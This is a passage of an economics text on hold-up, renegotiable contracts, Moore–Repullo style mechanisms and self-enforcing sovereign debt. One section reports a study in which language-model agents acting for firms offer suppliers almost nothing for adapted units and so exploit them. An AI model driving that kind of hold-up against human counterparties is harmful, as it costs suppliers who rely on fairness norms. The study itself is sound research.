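The effect of the renegotiable option is the hardest result to explain. In theory this option should lead to no more investment than having no contract, but it raised investment by 26 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a large gap less than 1% of the time. Investment was still 24 points lower than with the non-renegotiable option, so renegotiation removed about half of the option's advantage over no contract.

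### Why an agreed price might matter

Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) list several reasons people may invest despite the risk of hold-up: reputation, long-term relationships and investments that the other side can't see. None of these applies here, because each pair played once and the buyer could see whether the seller had adapted.

Fairness is a more promising explanation. A buyer who wanted to earn the same as the seller would pay 15 for an adapted unit, leaving each with 7, and 5 for an unadapted one, leaving each with 5. The seller would then gain 2 by adapting. If other buyers paid nothing, sellers who cared only about money would adapt only if they believed that more than 80% of buyers were fair. That threshold would be lower for sellers who also cared about the buyer's earnings.

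But a fair buyer would pay the same 15 with or without the option. According to Yao and colleagues, Hoppe and Schmitz therefore argue that standard models of social preferences, in which people care about each other's payoffs, predict the same investment in both cases. These models can help explain why 41.5% of sellers adapted without a contract, but not why the renegotiable option raised the share to 67.2%.

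The same is true of revenge. A seller who is offered 1 for an adapted unit can refuse, which costs the seller 1 and the buyer 21. Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (*Hold-up*, 2009) predicted that the threat of revenge would reduce hold-up only if the investor controlled the proceeds of the investment, and their experiment supported this. The seller in the adaptation game has that control until a sale, with or without a contract.

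Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract changes what people consider fair. Hart and Moore proposed in 2008 that contracts are reference points for what each party feels entitled to. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, explain that a contract limits what the parties feel entitled to, but may leave room for disagreement about what is fair within those limits. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to may then do a worse job, which economists call shading.

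In the adaptation game, a seller who has signed an option at 15 may regard an offer of 1 as a kind of cheating and refuse it. Without the contract, the same seller might think the buyer was driving a hard bargain. The buyer earns 7 by exercising the option, and would earn 21 if the seller accepted 1. A selfish buyer should therefore exercise the option only if the chance of refusal is above two-thirds. That seems a rather high rate of refusal, so the explanation probably also requires that some buyers feel bound by the price.

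Fehr, Hart and Zehnder had already tested the idea in a different setting. Buyers chose between a fixed price and a more flexible contract before anyone knew the seller's costs. A fixed price sometimes ruled out trade, so the flexible contract was better under standard theory. But sellers shaded much more under flexible contracts, and buyers often chose the fixed price. Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, repeated the experiment and added a treatment in which buyers didn't choose the contract type. They also found reference-point effects, but with substantial differences in shading. Sellers may react to what the buyer's choice reveals about the buyer as well as to the terms.

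Applying this evidence to the adaptation game raises another problem. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's experiment suggested that people accept a contract's terms as legitimate because competition produced them. In the adaptation game, one buyer faces one seller, so it is less clear why they should regard a price of 15 as legitimate. It may help that this price gives them equal earnings.

Signing the option might instead work like a promise to the seller to pay 15, even though the contract lets the buyer back out. In one of two papers from 2004, Ellingsen and Johannesson found that promises and threats both reduced hold-up, and that fairness made promises more credible than threats. In the other, investment was low when people couldn't communicate, but those who coordinated mostly reached fair outcomes. People who keep promises and people who feel entitled to contract terms would both invest more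 under the option, so we can't separate the two explanations using investment rates.

Another explanation is that some sellers didn't think far enough ahead. They may have seen that an adapted unit was worth more than 15 and assumed that the buyer would exercise the option. People do seem to respond less sharply to bargaining power than theory predicts. In *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle*, Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) studied cases in which the party that didn't invest could trade elsewhere. If that alternative is good enough to set the price, the investor only has to match it and keeps any further gain, so investment should be efficient. In the experiment, investment was below the efficient level. When the alternative wasn't good enough to set the price, hold-up was less severe than predicted.

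Hoppe and Schmitz themselves became more cautious about the cause of the result. Their 2009 working paper, *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?*, which the publisher lists under Hoppe-Fischer and Schmitz (2009), had 490 participants and presented reference points as an explanation. The published version has almost twice as many participants but says only that the result "might be attributed to" reference points.

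### Two language models play the game

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported how language models play the same game. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as sales and purchasing agents for two firms. They gave each model the full rules and told it to maximise its own firm's profit. Each model saw nothing of the other side except its moves. The games covered 96 business scenarios, such as adapting a water treatment unit to an aquarium's tank walls. Half the scenarios used the original amounts, in thousands of dollars, and half used amounts three times as large.

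With the non-renegotiable option, the seller adapted in all 288 games. No seller adapted in the 864 games with a renegotiable option, a reference price, or no contract. In the reference-price games, the rules listed 15 as a commonly quoted price but didn't bind anyone to it. Under a fixed price, every buyer refused to sign. All of these results match the theory.

One seller with a renegotiable option reasoned that the buyer would let the option lapse and offer about 0 whatever the seller did. It concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

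No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so Yao and colleagues tested whether buyers would have rewarded one that did. They told separate buyers that the seller had already adapted the unit. None of these buyers exercised the option or offered more than 1, even for a unit worth 22. If sellers had accepted these offers, adapting would have lost them 7.8 to 8.0 on average.

Removing the instruction to maximise profit made no difference to investment. Yao and colleagues also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue, in case the question prompted them to work out the answer. Sellers still adapted in every game with the non-renegotiable option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. The models were still assigned to act for a buyer or a seller, and the rules still stated what each would earn. The experiment doesn't show how an agent would behave if its firm told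 it to treat people fairly or to honour agreed prices.

### Calculation or a remembered answer

Hold-up is a standard topic in economics, so the models might have matched the game to the textbook case and reproduced its answer. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that adapting was a mistake even under the non-renegotiable option.

In one version, the option price was 10 and the unit was worth 14 to the buyer without adaptation. The buyer would exercise the option anyway, so the seller could only lose by adapting. A seller that adapted whenever there was an option, or whenever the option price exceeded the cost, would have adapted here by mistake. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted, but every seller did when the new numbers made adapting profitable.

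In another version, adapting cost 30 and the option price was 21, so adapting would secure the sale but lose the seller 9. This version could reveal a seller that adapted whenever the price exceeded the unit's unadapted value. But signing such a contract was pointless, and the GPT-6.1 Sol sellers never signed one. Both parties signed in only nine games, all with Claude Opus 5.5 as the seller, and it never adapted.

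These tests are good evidence that the models used the numbers when the option was non-renegotiable. They are weaker evidence for renegotiable options, because theory predicts no investment under these at any price. Changing the price therefore can't distinguish a model that computed the answer from one that had memorized that renegotiable options fail.

In a separate game, Yao and colleagues changed who sets the price, which does reverse the prediction. In one scenario, a film studio can prepare its stage for a supplier's equipment. The equipment is worth 80 to the studio without preparation. Spending 15 raises this to 145, spending 30 to 167.5, and spending 45 to 172.5. If the studio sets the price, it does best to spend 30. If the supplier's pricing program sets it, the studio is left with only 0.5 before subtracting the cost of preparation, so it should spend nothing.

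Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the best investment in all 768 decisions of this kind. They evidently invest when they can keep the return, though a simple pricing program may be easier to predict than another agent.

Two smaller models did much worse. When they could name the price and knew only the rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up 31.8 on average and GPT-5.6 Luna gave up 88.9, out of a possible 137. Luna lost most of this by offering the supplier far more than it needed to. A firm that uses a smaller, cheaper model can't assume it will bargain as the theory predicts.

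The evidence is also narrower than the large number of identical results suggests. The results show that the outcome didn't depend on the wording or the type of business, but they come mainly from two models. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 never played against itself. The human results come from a different laboratory protocol, in which people played for money. Both models knew exactly what the product was worth to the other side, which firms rarely do.

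Yao and colleagues mention a similar finding about a different kind of contract. In a 2025 experiment by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, language models that had to motivate a worker chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often relied on trust and a bonus.

### If norms have been protecting investment

The difference between people and models doesn't prove that human norms protect investment. People may have invested because they didn't foresee the renegotiation, in which case experience might make them stop even if they never dealt with an AI agent. It would help to know how much human buyers paid for adapted units, and whether a reference price nobody had agreed to would raise human investment too.

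But suppose norms were the reason. A supplier and a customer who honour a renegotiable option at 15 earn 7 each. If they hand the deal over to agents like these, the supplier's agent won't adapt the unit, and the customer's agent will buy it for almost nothing. The customer then earns about 10 and the supplier about 0. Their combined earnings fall by 4, but the customer has no reason to complain because he is better off.

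The supplier might therefore have to pay the customer to accept a contract that works. With a non-renegotiable option at 15, each would earn 7 again. The customer would prefer the 10 it gets without adaptation, but the supplier could pay it 5 to sign, leaving the customer with 12 and the supplier with 2. They would have to know enough about the unit's value to set the option price between 10 and 22. They would also have to prevent renegotiation, which is difficult when courts tend not to enforce bans on it.

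A supplier that still relied on the norm could do worse. If it adapted the unit and the customer's agent then offered 1, the supplier would lose 7 by accepting. A human supplier might refuse out of anger, and a buyer that expected this might offer more. Yao and colleagues didn't test games between people and models, but they didn't tell the buyers whether the seller was a person, and the buyers still offered almost nothing.

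Norms may also protect less investment in business than in the laboratory. A buyer in Hoppe and Schmitz's game could gain up to 15 euros by letting the option lapse on an adapted unit. That is far more than the 42 cents at stake in Cooper and Kühn's pricing experiment, but far less than a firm might gain by holding up a supplier. If purchasing managers already exploit their suppliers when enough money is at stake, replacing those managers with software changes less than we would expect from the experiments.

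Repeated dealings might protect the supplier without any norm, but only if it can punish a customer that lets the option lapse. The supplier would have to stop selling altogether, because if it still sold unadapted units for almost nothing, the customer would earn 10 each time instead of 7. The customer would gain 15 once by holding up the supplier and then lose 7 in every later period, so the threat would deter it if δ were at least 0.68. But both would then want to resume trade in unadapted units. If they split the gains equally, the customer would earn 5 per period, only 2 less than before the hold-up, and δ would have to be at least 0.88.

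## Mechanisms whose penalties the parties would rather waive

In the adaptation game, the buyer and the seller both know whether she has spent 8 to raise the unit's value to him from 10 to 22, but a court doesn't, so a contract can't make the price depend directly on her investment. It might do so indirectly, by giving the parties a reason to tell the court the truth. Moore and Repullo (1988) proved that in a wide range of economic settings, people who share information can reach almost any outcome that depends on it, in at most three stages and often with only two people.

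### A report, a challenge and a fine

The following contract uses their idea.

- The buyer reports that the unit is worth 22 or 10. If the seller doesn't object, he buys it at that price.
- If he reports 10, the seller can challenge him. He then pays her a fine of 20 and chooses between buying the unit for 18 and not buying it.
- If he buys it, the challenge succeeds and she keeps the fine. If he doesn't, the challenge fails and she pays 40 to a third party.

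Suppose the seller has adapted the unit, and the buyer reports 10 to save 12. If she challenges, he pays the fine and then buys the unit, because it is worth 4 more to him than the price of 18. He loses 16 overall, whereas he would have lost nothing by telling the truth. The seller gets 38 if she challenges and only 10 if she doesn't, so the buyer can expect a challenge and truthfully reports 22.

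Suppose instead that she hasn't adapted the unit, and he truthfully reports 10. If she challenges, she collects 20, but he won't pay 18 for something worth 10. She then owes 40, for a net loss of 20, so she accepts the report.

The seller therefore gets 22 for an adapted unit and 10 for an unadapted one, and nobody pays a fine in either case. After the cost of 8, she earns 14 by adapting, so she adapts. The buyer earns nothing either way, so the seller has to pay him in advance to sign.

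### What renegotiation does to the test and the fine

The offer at 18 tests what the unit is worth. The test relies on the parties not trading after the buyer refuses, but both would gain from a sale at a lower price. If they split the gains equally, an adapted unit sells for 11. A buyer who has lied then gains 11 by refusing the offer and only 4 by accepting it, so he refuses. The seller owes 40 even though her challenge was justified, so she won't challenge if she foresees this.

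A lower test price fixes this. At a price of 8, the buyer gains 14 by accepting an adapted unit and 11 by refusing it. With an unadapted unit, he gains 2 by accepting and 5 by refusing. He therefore accepts only adapted units, so his choice again reveals the value.

The fine is harder to repair. Maskin and Tirole point out in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the parties would rather write a new contract than hand money to a third party. If they split the 40 equally, the buyer gains 31 by refusing an adapted unit, 20 from the waived fine and 11 from the later sale. He therefore lies and refuses it, which leaves him with 11 overall instead of 0. The seller now gets 11 for an adapted unit and 10 for an unadapted one, and the difference of 1 doesn't justify spending 8.

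If the 40 went to the buyer, the parties would have nothing to waive, but a lying buyer would have an even stronger incentive to make the challenge fail.

### The most that any contract can achieve

In *Implementation and Renegotiation* (1999), which had circulated in draft since 1987, Maskin and Moore ask what any mechanism can achieve if the parties always renegotiate inefficient outcomes. They treat renegotiation as a known function that takes the mechanism's prescribed outcome and the true circumstances, and gives the outcome the parties end up with. They assume that everyone can predict this final outcome, that it is efficient, and that nobody does worse than under the prescribed one. The designer chooses the rules of the mechanism but has to take the bargaining as given.

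How the parties bargain can affect what they ask for in the first place. Suppose a builder who hates working with stone lets a client choose between a stone floor and a timber floor at full price. A client who prefers timber might ask for stone if he expects the builder to offer him timber at a discount instead. If the builder would offer timber only at full price, the client may as well ask for it at the start.

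Maskin and Moore's argument limits every possible contract in the adaptation game. Suppose the seller claims to have adapted the unit and the buyer denies it. The court can't tell who is lying, so the contract has to prescribe the same outcome in either case. If the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer must not gain by denying it, so the price of an adapted unit can be no higher than what he would pay after this dispute. If she hasn't, she must not gain by claiming she has, so the price of an unadapted unit can be no lower than what she would receive after the same dispute.

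The difference between the two prices therefore can't exceed the difference between the payments after the dispute. If the contract prescribes a sale, the payment is the same in both cases. If it prescribes no sale, the parties renegotiate and trade at 11 or 5, a difference of 6. If it chooses at random between a sale and no sale, the difference is between 0 and 6. Adapting costs 8, which is more than the largest possible difference, so no contract can make it worthwhile. As Maskin and Moore put it, the seller can recoup at most fifty cents of every dollar of benefit that she gives the buyer.

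This limit depends on the seller receiving exactly what the buyer pays. Maskin and Moore avoid it by adding a third party. The seller says whether she has adapted the unit. If she says no, the price is 10. If she says yes, the buyer can pay 22 or challenge her. After a challenge, the contract prescribes no sale, and the buyer owes the third party 14. The buyer and seller then trade anyway, at 11 if the unit is adapted and 5 if it is not. If the seller's claim is true, the buyer would lose 3 by challenging, so he pays the 22. If it is false, he would lose 12 by paying and only 9 by challenging, so he challenges. The seller then gets 5, whereas she would have got 10 by telling the truth.

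This scheme survives renegotiation of the sale only if the third party actually receives the 14. If the buyer and seller can settle after a challenge and share the 14, he will challenge even a true claim, because he gains 4. She then gets 18 for an adapted unit and 12 for an unadapted one, so the difference is 6 again. Maskin and Moore leave open whether a contract can rule out such collusion.

Another way round the limit uses the parties' dislike of risk. After a challenge, the buyer pays the seller instead of a third party, but a random draw sets the amount. Suppose the payment averages 9 but varies so much that the buyer finds it as bad as paying 14 for certain, and the seller finds it only as good as receiving 4 for certain. The buyer then has the same reasons as before to accept true claims and challenge false ones. A seller who lies gets the equivalent of 5 + 4 = 9, less than the 10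 she would get by telling the truth.

The draw hurts both parties, as burning a deposit would, but they can't undo the harm afterwards because, once they know the amount, any change that helps one hurts the other. They could gain only by cancelling the draw in advance, so it has to follow the challenge immediately. Maskin and Tirole report Oliver Hart's suggestion that one party might buy insurance against the draw. They reply that the parties could keep the details of the randomising device, such as a computer program, secret. Maskin and Moore say they disagree with each other about whether such a draw is practicable.

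### What an investor gains from a contract

Segal and Whinston (2002), in *The Mirrlees Approach to Mechanism Design with Renegotiation*, study the same problem by asking how a small change in circumstances affects each party's payoff. When the parties care only about money and split the gains from renegotiation equally, this gives a simple formula for the return on a little more investment:

investor's return = ½ × (rise in the total gains from trade) + ½ × (rise in the investor's default payoff − rise in the other party's default payoff)

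The formula holds because the investor ends up with its payoff from the default outcome plus half of whatever renegotiation adds.

It also explains why contracts in the earlier section helped with some investments and not others. Tooling that lowers the seller's costs raises her default payoff under a contract for 6 units, so the contract adds to her return. Adapting a unit raises the buyer's default payoff under a contract to sell it to him, so the contract reduces her return. With no contract, adapting the unit changes neither default payoff, and she gets half of 12. She could get more only if adapting it made some default outcome better for her or worse for the buyer.

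Asking the parties for reports can change which default applies, but the formula still holds. After renegotiation they share the same total whatever they report, so any gain one makes by changing a report is the other's loss. Because each is already making the best report available, neither gains much by adjusting it when circumstances change slightly, and almost all of the effect comes from the change in the default's value.

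Unequal bargaining power changes the weights in the formula. If the buyer can set the price after the investment, the seller's return depends only on her own default payoff, and adapting the unit earns her nothing.

This matters for a stricter test that Neeman and Pavlov proposed in 2013. They look for mechanisms that are proof against any later renegotiation, so the designer doesn't need to know how the parties will bargain. In the adaptation game, no mechanism works for every way of bargaining, because none works when the buyer names the price. Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, instead specify how the parties bargain. In their model, the uninformed party can propose a new mechanism to the informed party after they have played the original one.

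### Who carries out the trade

The limit of 6 also assumes that a court or some other outsider imposes whatever the contract prescribes. Watson (2007) studied how the effect of renegotiation depends on the way trade takes place, such as whether a person has to deliver or accept the goods.

In the earlier example of theatre scenery, the buyer's option lasts until the curtain goes up, so the seller gets 15 if she has adapted the scenery and 5 if she hasn't. The difference of 10 covers the cost of 8. The same terms lead to different default outcomes because the buyer, who knows what the scenery is worth, decides whether to take it. If the buyer and seller could still bargain after the option lapsed, the limit of 6 would apply again.

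Serrano's *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation* (2004) replied to an earlier version of Watson's argument. Serrano found that if a contract must rule out every undesirable equilibrium, non-forcing contracts fail exactly where they go beyond the limits Maskin and Moore identified. This objection seems less serious in the scenery example, since only the buyer acts at the end and he has a clear best choice. If both parties had to act at once, each might stay away expecting the other to do the same.

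### Whether contracts are incomplete because the future is hard to describe

Economists who study ownership and other simple arrangements often assume that the parties can't describe in advance what they will want to trade. Maskin and Tirole argue that this assumption doesn't justify ruling out better contracts, because these economists also assume that the parties can work out what they expect to earn from an investment. If so, the parties can write a contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

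In Maskin and Tirole's simplest example, one good will be worth v to the buyer and all others will be worthless, but nobody knows in advance which good it will be. The contract lets the seller describe a good later, and the buyer can buy it for v or refuse it. Since he won't pay for anything else, she describes the right one. For more complicated cases, Maskin and Tirole use reports, challenges and fines. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the parties do just as well without being able to describe the future, as long as they can commit not to renegotiate.

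There are exceptions, such as when the missing detail would have been evidence. Suppose a worker's widgets come out blue if he has worked hard and red if he hasn't, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract could pay him only for blue widgets, but the parties can't write that contract if they can't foresee the colours. They can't rely on later reports of the colour either, because it doesn't affect what anyone wants.

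Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* and Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, both from 1999, find that contracts can be worthless when the parties can't commit not to renegotiate and there are many goods they might trade.

Suppose the right good will be worth 22 to the buyer and cost the seller 6 to make, and the seller can invest in advance to lower this cost. The contract sets a price of 15 and lets her name the good. If she names the right one, she earns 9. If she names a worthless good that costs nothing to make, then without renegotiation she would earn 15 and the buyer would lose 15. They instead renegotiate and split equally the gain of 16 from switching to the right good, so she ends up with 23.

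Letting the buyer name the good doesn't help. He can ask for a luxury version that is also worth 22 to him but costs the seller 40. She would pay him to accept the right good instead, and he would end up with 24 rather than 7. Whoever names the good, the default payoffs don't depend on the cost of making the right one, so by Segal and Whinston's formula the seller keeps only half of any saving in that cost, the same as with no contract.

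If the parties named a good when they signed the contract, and a hundred goods were equally likely to be the right one, the seller would on average keep only 50.5% of any saving.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If they can, the seller can't profit from naming a worthless good, because the buyer can walk away permanently. Maskin and Tirole doubt that perfectly rational people would be unable to commit. Maskin and Moore assume in their joint paper that commitment is impossible, but they note both that Maskin has argued that fully rational parties ought to be able to commit and that Moore has written a rebuttal with Hart.

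Maskin and Tirole prove that, in the kinds of model economists usually study, random fines can still make up for the parties' inability to describe goods in advance, even with renegotiation, if the parties are at least slightly risk averse. So someone who accepts that renegotiation is unavoidable also has to explain why people can't use random fines.

Maskin and Tirole aren't persuaded by the objection that nobody writes contracts like these, because they designed their mechanisms to find out what rational people could achieve, not to give practical advice. They think explaining simple contracts may ultimately require a theory of limited rationality.

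### Slight doubts and angry buyers

The argument also matters outside contract theory. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) note in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* that many results in the economics of organisations depend on information that people can observe but can't prove. If these mechanisms worked as predicted, people could use them to make such information verifiable.

But even without renegotiation, a mechanism may fail if each party isn't quite sure what the other knows. Suppose that under the original contract, with the test price of 18, the unit is equally likely to be worth 22 or 10. Each party inspects it, and each inspection is independently wrong 1% of the time. If the two inspections disagree, the unit is worth 16 on average.

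Suppose the buyer always reports what he finds. If he finds a value of 10, he won't pay 18, even if he learns that the seller found 22. A challenge to a report of 10 would therefore fail, so the seller never makes one, even when she finds 22. But then the buyer can safely report 10 every time. Always telling the truth is therefore not an equilibrium, even if the inspections are wrong only once in a million times.

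In this example the damage is small. In one equilibrium, a buyer whose inspection shows 22 lies about 2% of the time, just often enough to make challenges worthwhile. But *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that arbitrarily small uncertainty can prevent Moore and Repullo's mechanism from producing even approximately truthful reports. Such uncertainty can also create equilibria with bad outcomes.

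They extend the second result to every mechanism with several stages, if the rule it is meant to implement isn't "Maskin monotonic". A rule is Maskin monotonic if it keeps choosing an outcome as long as that outcome hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. The price rule here isn't, because it raises the price to 22 when the unit is adapted, even though adapting the unit makes buying it at 10 more attractive to the buyer and doesn't change how the seller feels about that price. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) gives the example of firms that pay more to workers with better outside options. It also argues that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only uncertainty in which this is true. The buyer here may therefore be unusual, since he misjudges the unit's value to him as often as the seller does.

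Aghion and colleagues suggest that outside options can improve efficiency when the parties have different information, and that owning an asset can provide one. This gives a new reason to use ownership as a remedy.

In a laboratory experiment, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had buyers and sellers use a Moore and Repullo mechanism. Participants lied in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth.

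In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines provoke people to retaliate, even when the challenge against them is justified. Under the contract above, a buyer who has lied and paid the fine can still gain 4 by buying the adapted unit for 18. If he refuses out of spite, he loses only that 4, but the seller ends up with −20 instead of 38. She should therefore challenge only if she thinks the chance of a refusal is below 48%. Larger fines barely change this threshold, and they may make the buyer angrier.

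Fehr, Powell and Wilkening could explain the behaviour they observed by adding a taste for reciprocity to the theory. They used the extended theory to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. Retaliation might also protect a fine from renegotiation, because an angry buyer may refuse to help the seller avoid the fine of 40, even for a share of the money.

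## Debt and treaties with no court to enforce them

A court could enforce the contracts in the previous section, even if it couldn't observe everything the parties could. Agreements with governments often lack even that limited enforcement. A lender may win a judgment against a government that stops paying, but it will usually find little to seize. No court can make a country cut its pollution. These agreements therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps them out of its own interest. But the parties may all later prefer to drop the threats that give them this interest.

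### Why a government might repay its debts

*Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) argues that a government repays because it will want to borrow again. In its model, a country's income alternates between bad years and good ones. The country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, and if it ever defaults, nobody lends to it again.

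Suppose a country's income is 64 in bad years and 144 in good ones, and its well-being each year is the square root of what it consumes. The discount factor δ is 0.9, and lenders charge the matching interest rate, so a loan of 27 costs 30 to repay a year later. In a good year, repaying 30 lowers the country's well-being from 12 to 10.68, a loss of 1.32. Repaying lets it borrow 27 in the next bad year, which raises its well-being then from 8 to 9.54. That gain is worth 1.39 today, so the country repays. It faces the same choice in every later good year, so it repays then too.

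A loan of 36 would be slightly too large, because repaying 40 would lower the country's utility by 1.802, while the next loan would add only 1.8 in present value. Lenders therefore cap loans just under 36, although the country would like to borrow about 38. Charging more interest would not help, because a government that plans to default doesn't care about the rate.

The ceiling depends heavily on how much income varies. If income alternated between 81 and 121, no loan would be safe, because the country could get by without credit. A country that expects steady growth is also risky to lend to in this model. It wants to borrow now and repay once it is richer, but by then it will have little use for more loans.

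Actual incomes are less predictable. After several bad years, a country may find repayment too painful even though it values access to credit. Eaton and Gersovitz suggest that lenders might then postpone repayment, as long as they can tell bad luck from bad management. If they postponed every repayment, the threat of exclusion from credit would not deter default.

### What happens if the country can save

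Bulow and Rogoff prove in *Sovereign Debt* (1988, published 1989) that the threat of being cut off from future loans isn't enough to make a country repay any debt if it can still save abroad. In the example, the country pays 30 in each good year so that it can borrow 27 in the next bad year. It could instead deposit 24.3 in a foreign bank at the same interest rate and have the same 27 in the bad year.

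Suppose it defaults in a good year and starts saving instead.

| | Consumption in bad years | Consumption in good years |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow 27 and repay 30 | 91 | 114 |
| Neither borrow nor save | 64 | 144 |
| Default, then save 24.3 in each good year | 91 | 119.7 |

The country consumes as much as before in bad years and 5.7 more in good ones, however patient it is and however much it dislikes fluctuations. Lenders who foresee the default won't make the first loan.

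A country that defaults while its debt is small may lose a large new loan it was about to receive. In their general proof, Bulow and Rogoff therefore have the country wait to default until its debt is as large as it will ever be relative to the value of its future income. From then on, the repayments it would have made are enough to fund its savings. If its income is uncertain, the country buys insurance and pays the premium in advance, so no one ever again has to trust it to pay.

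Cole and Kehoe give a simpler version of the proof in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* (1997), but dispute Bulow and Rogoff's conclusion that lending depends on direct sanctions, such as interference with a defaulter's trade. Cole and Kehoe argue that a default may also make people distrust the government in other dealings. In their model, a government that cheats its bankers can no longer hire workers, who expect it to cheat them too. In the example above, a default that also cost the country 6 in every good year would no longer be worthwhile.

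For another relationship to support a country's debt, the country must always value that relationship. Two separate loans can't support each other, because defaulting on both saves twice as much. A relationship that will eventually end doesn't help either, as when two countries share an oil field that will run dry. Cole and Kehoe also find equilibria in which workers ignore a default, so the government can't borrow.

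### Debt as a bargaining position

If creditors can interfere with a debtor country's trade, both sides would rather agree on a payment than see a shipment stopped, which would hurt the country and bring the creditors little. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) treats this bargaining as continual. The country can always ask for new terms, so creditors can't rely on a promise to pay more than they could get by bargaining.

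Suppose the country's exports sell for 100 a year abroad, and a default would cost it 12% of that in rerouted shipments and seizures. (Peruvian officials estimated 10 to 15% for their country.) The creditors can then get at most 12 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the debt is worth at most 240, even if the country owes 400. Cancelling 80 of the 400 would not change the payments or the debt's value. Bulow and Rogoff therefore expect little benefit from proposals to forgive 10 or 20% of a heavily indebted country's loans.

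The creditors may get less than the damage they can threaten. In the model, their share of export revenue is the smallest of three amounts:

- the share of export revenue that the country would lose by trading while in default
- the share that it would lose by consuming the goods at home
- the share that the creditors could obtain by bargaining, (s + i)/(2s + i + r)

Suppose stored goods spoil at a rate s of 20%, the country's own rate of impatience i is 10%, and creditors can earn an interest rate r of 5% elsewhere. Suppose also that the country would lose 80% of the revenue either by trading in default or by consuming the goods at home. The creditors then get 54.5% of the revenue. They can't demand the full 80% because the country can keep its goods in port and make a counteroffer.

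If interest rates rise unexpectedly to 8%, the creditors' share falls to 51.7%, because they are now more eager to invest the money elsewhere. So a rise in interest rates can lower payments, even on a loan whose official rate rises too. Bulow and Rogoff think this may help explain the defaults of the 1980s.

Other countries lose from a trade disruption, so their governments may also contribute to a deal between the two sides to avoid it. If lenders expect this, they will lend more at the start.

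### Lending when neither side can commit

In *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (1998, published in 2000), Kletzer and Wright ask who would keep the country's savings safe. A foreign bank that accepts a deposit of 24.3 has to return 27 a year later. If no court will make the country repay its loans, perhaps none will make the bank return the deposit. Kletzer and Wright therefore assume that nobody can commit to a future payment.

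They also replace permanent exclusion with a punishment that survives renegotiation. In the example with a loan of 27, the country gets no loan in the first bad year after a default. In the next good year, it can resume borrowing by paying the lender about 37 instead of the usual 30. At that price, resuming is worth no more to the country than never borrowing again, so the punishment is as harsh as permanent exclusion. But the lender prefers to wait for the 37, because it would only break even if it forgave the country and made a new loan at once.

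This resembles the penance in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the victim also profits from the punishment. Here, however, other lenders could undermine the punishment. Suppose a second bank lends 27 to the country in the bad year after the default. When the country is due to repay 30, the first lender can offer to resume lending for a payment of only 25. The country accepts and never repays the second bank. A bank that foresees this won't lend. Kletzer and Wright call this cheating the cheater, and they show that no group of lenders can gain by making a separate agreement with the country.

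For this to work, the second bank has to know that the country already has a lender. Kletzer and Wright suggest that this is the main purpose of a written loan contract, since the parties renegotiate the payments anyway. Lending also requires patience. Kletzer and Wright calculate that a country that dislikes fluctuations fairly strongly, and whose income varies as much as Latin America's did in the 1980s, can achieve some smoothing when δ exceeds 0.92 and complete smoothing when it is at least 0.96. A government that expects to lose the next election may not be that patient.

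The disagreement with Bulow and Rogoff is largely about what happens to the defaulter's savings. Courts in rich countries make banks honour deposits, which favours Bulow and Rogoff's assumption, but the same courts may let creditors seize those deposits. Bulow and Rogoff regard such seizure as a legal sanction, while Eaton and Gersovitz had already cited it as a reason a defaulter might have to save in gold.

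### What happened after real defaults

Defaults have been common, but lenders have often done well anyway. Eaton and Gersovitz report that at the end of 1935, Latin American governments were behind on the interest on 77% of the dollar loans that Americans held. Kletzer and Wright cite a study by Eichengreen and Portes in which American loans to national governments in the 1920s earned 4.6% a year overall, against 4.1% on US Treasury bonds. Lenders had been promised 7 to 8%, so they had apparently charged enough to cover a good deal of default. In a larger study by Lindert and Morton, covering 1,552 bonds of ten governments, lenders were promised about 2 percentage points more than their own governments' bonds paid, and earned 0.42 points more.

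Cruces and Trebesch (2013) estimated that private creditors lost an average of 37% in 180 restructurings of government debt between 1970 and 2010. Economists call this loss a haircut. Benjamin and Wright (2009) studied 90 defaults and found that creditors lost about 40%, that a settlement took almost eight years on average, and that the typical country came out of default with more debt than it had at the start.

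Those delays are a problem for the bargaining model, in which the parties settle immediately because each knows what the other will accept. Bulow and Rogoff admit that their model would need private information to explain delay. Benjamin and Wright argue that delay can also arise because the country might default on the settlement too. A creditor can't rely on promises of future payments from a country that is still in trouble, so both sides may prefer to wait until it recovers.

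The evidence on whether default makes later borrowing harder is mixed. Bulow and Rogoff cite historical studies in which a country's past repayment record had little effect on its ability to borrow, although it usually had to settle its old defaults first. Cruces and Trebesch found that countries that imposed larger losses on their creditors went on to pay higher interest and waited longer to return to the market. This fits the idea that lenders punish defaults, but countries that impose large losses may be in worse shape to begin with.

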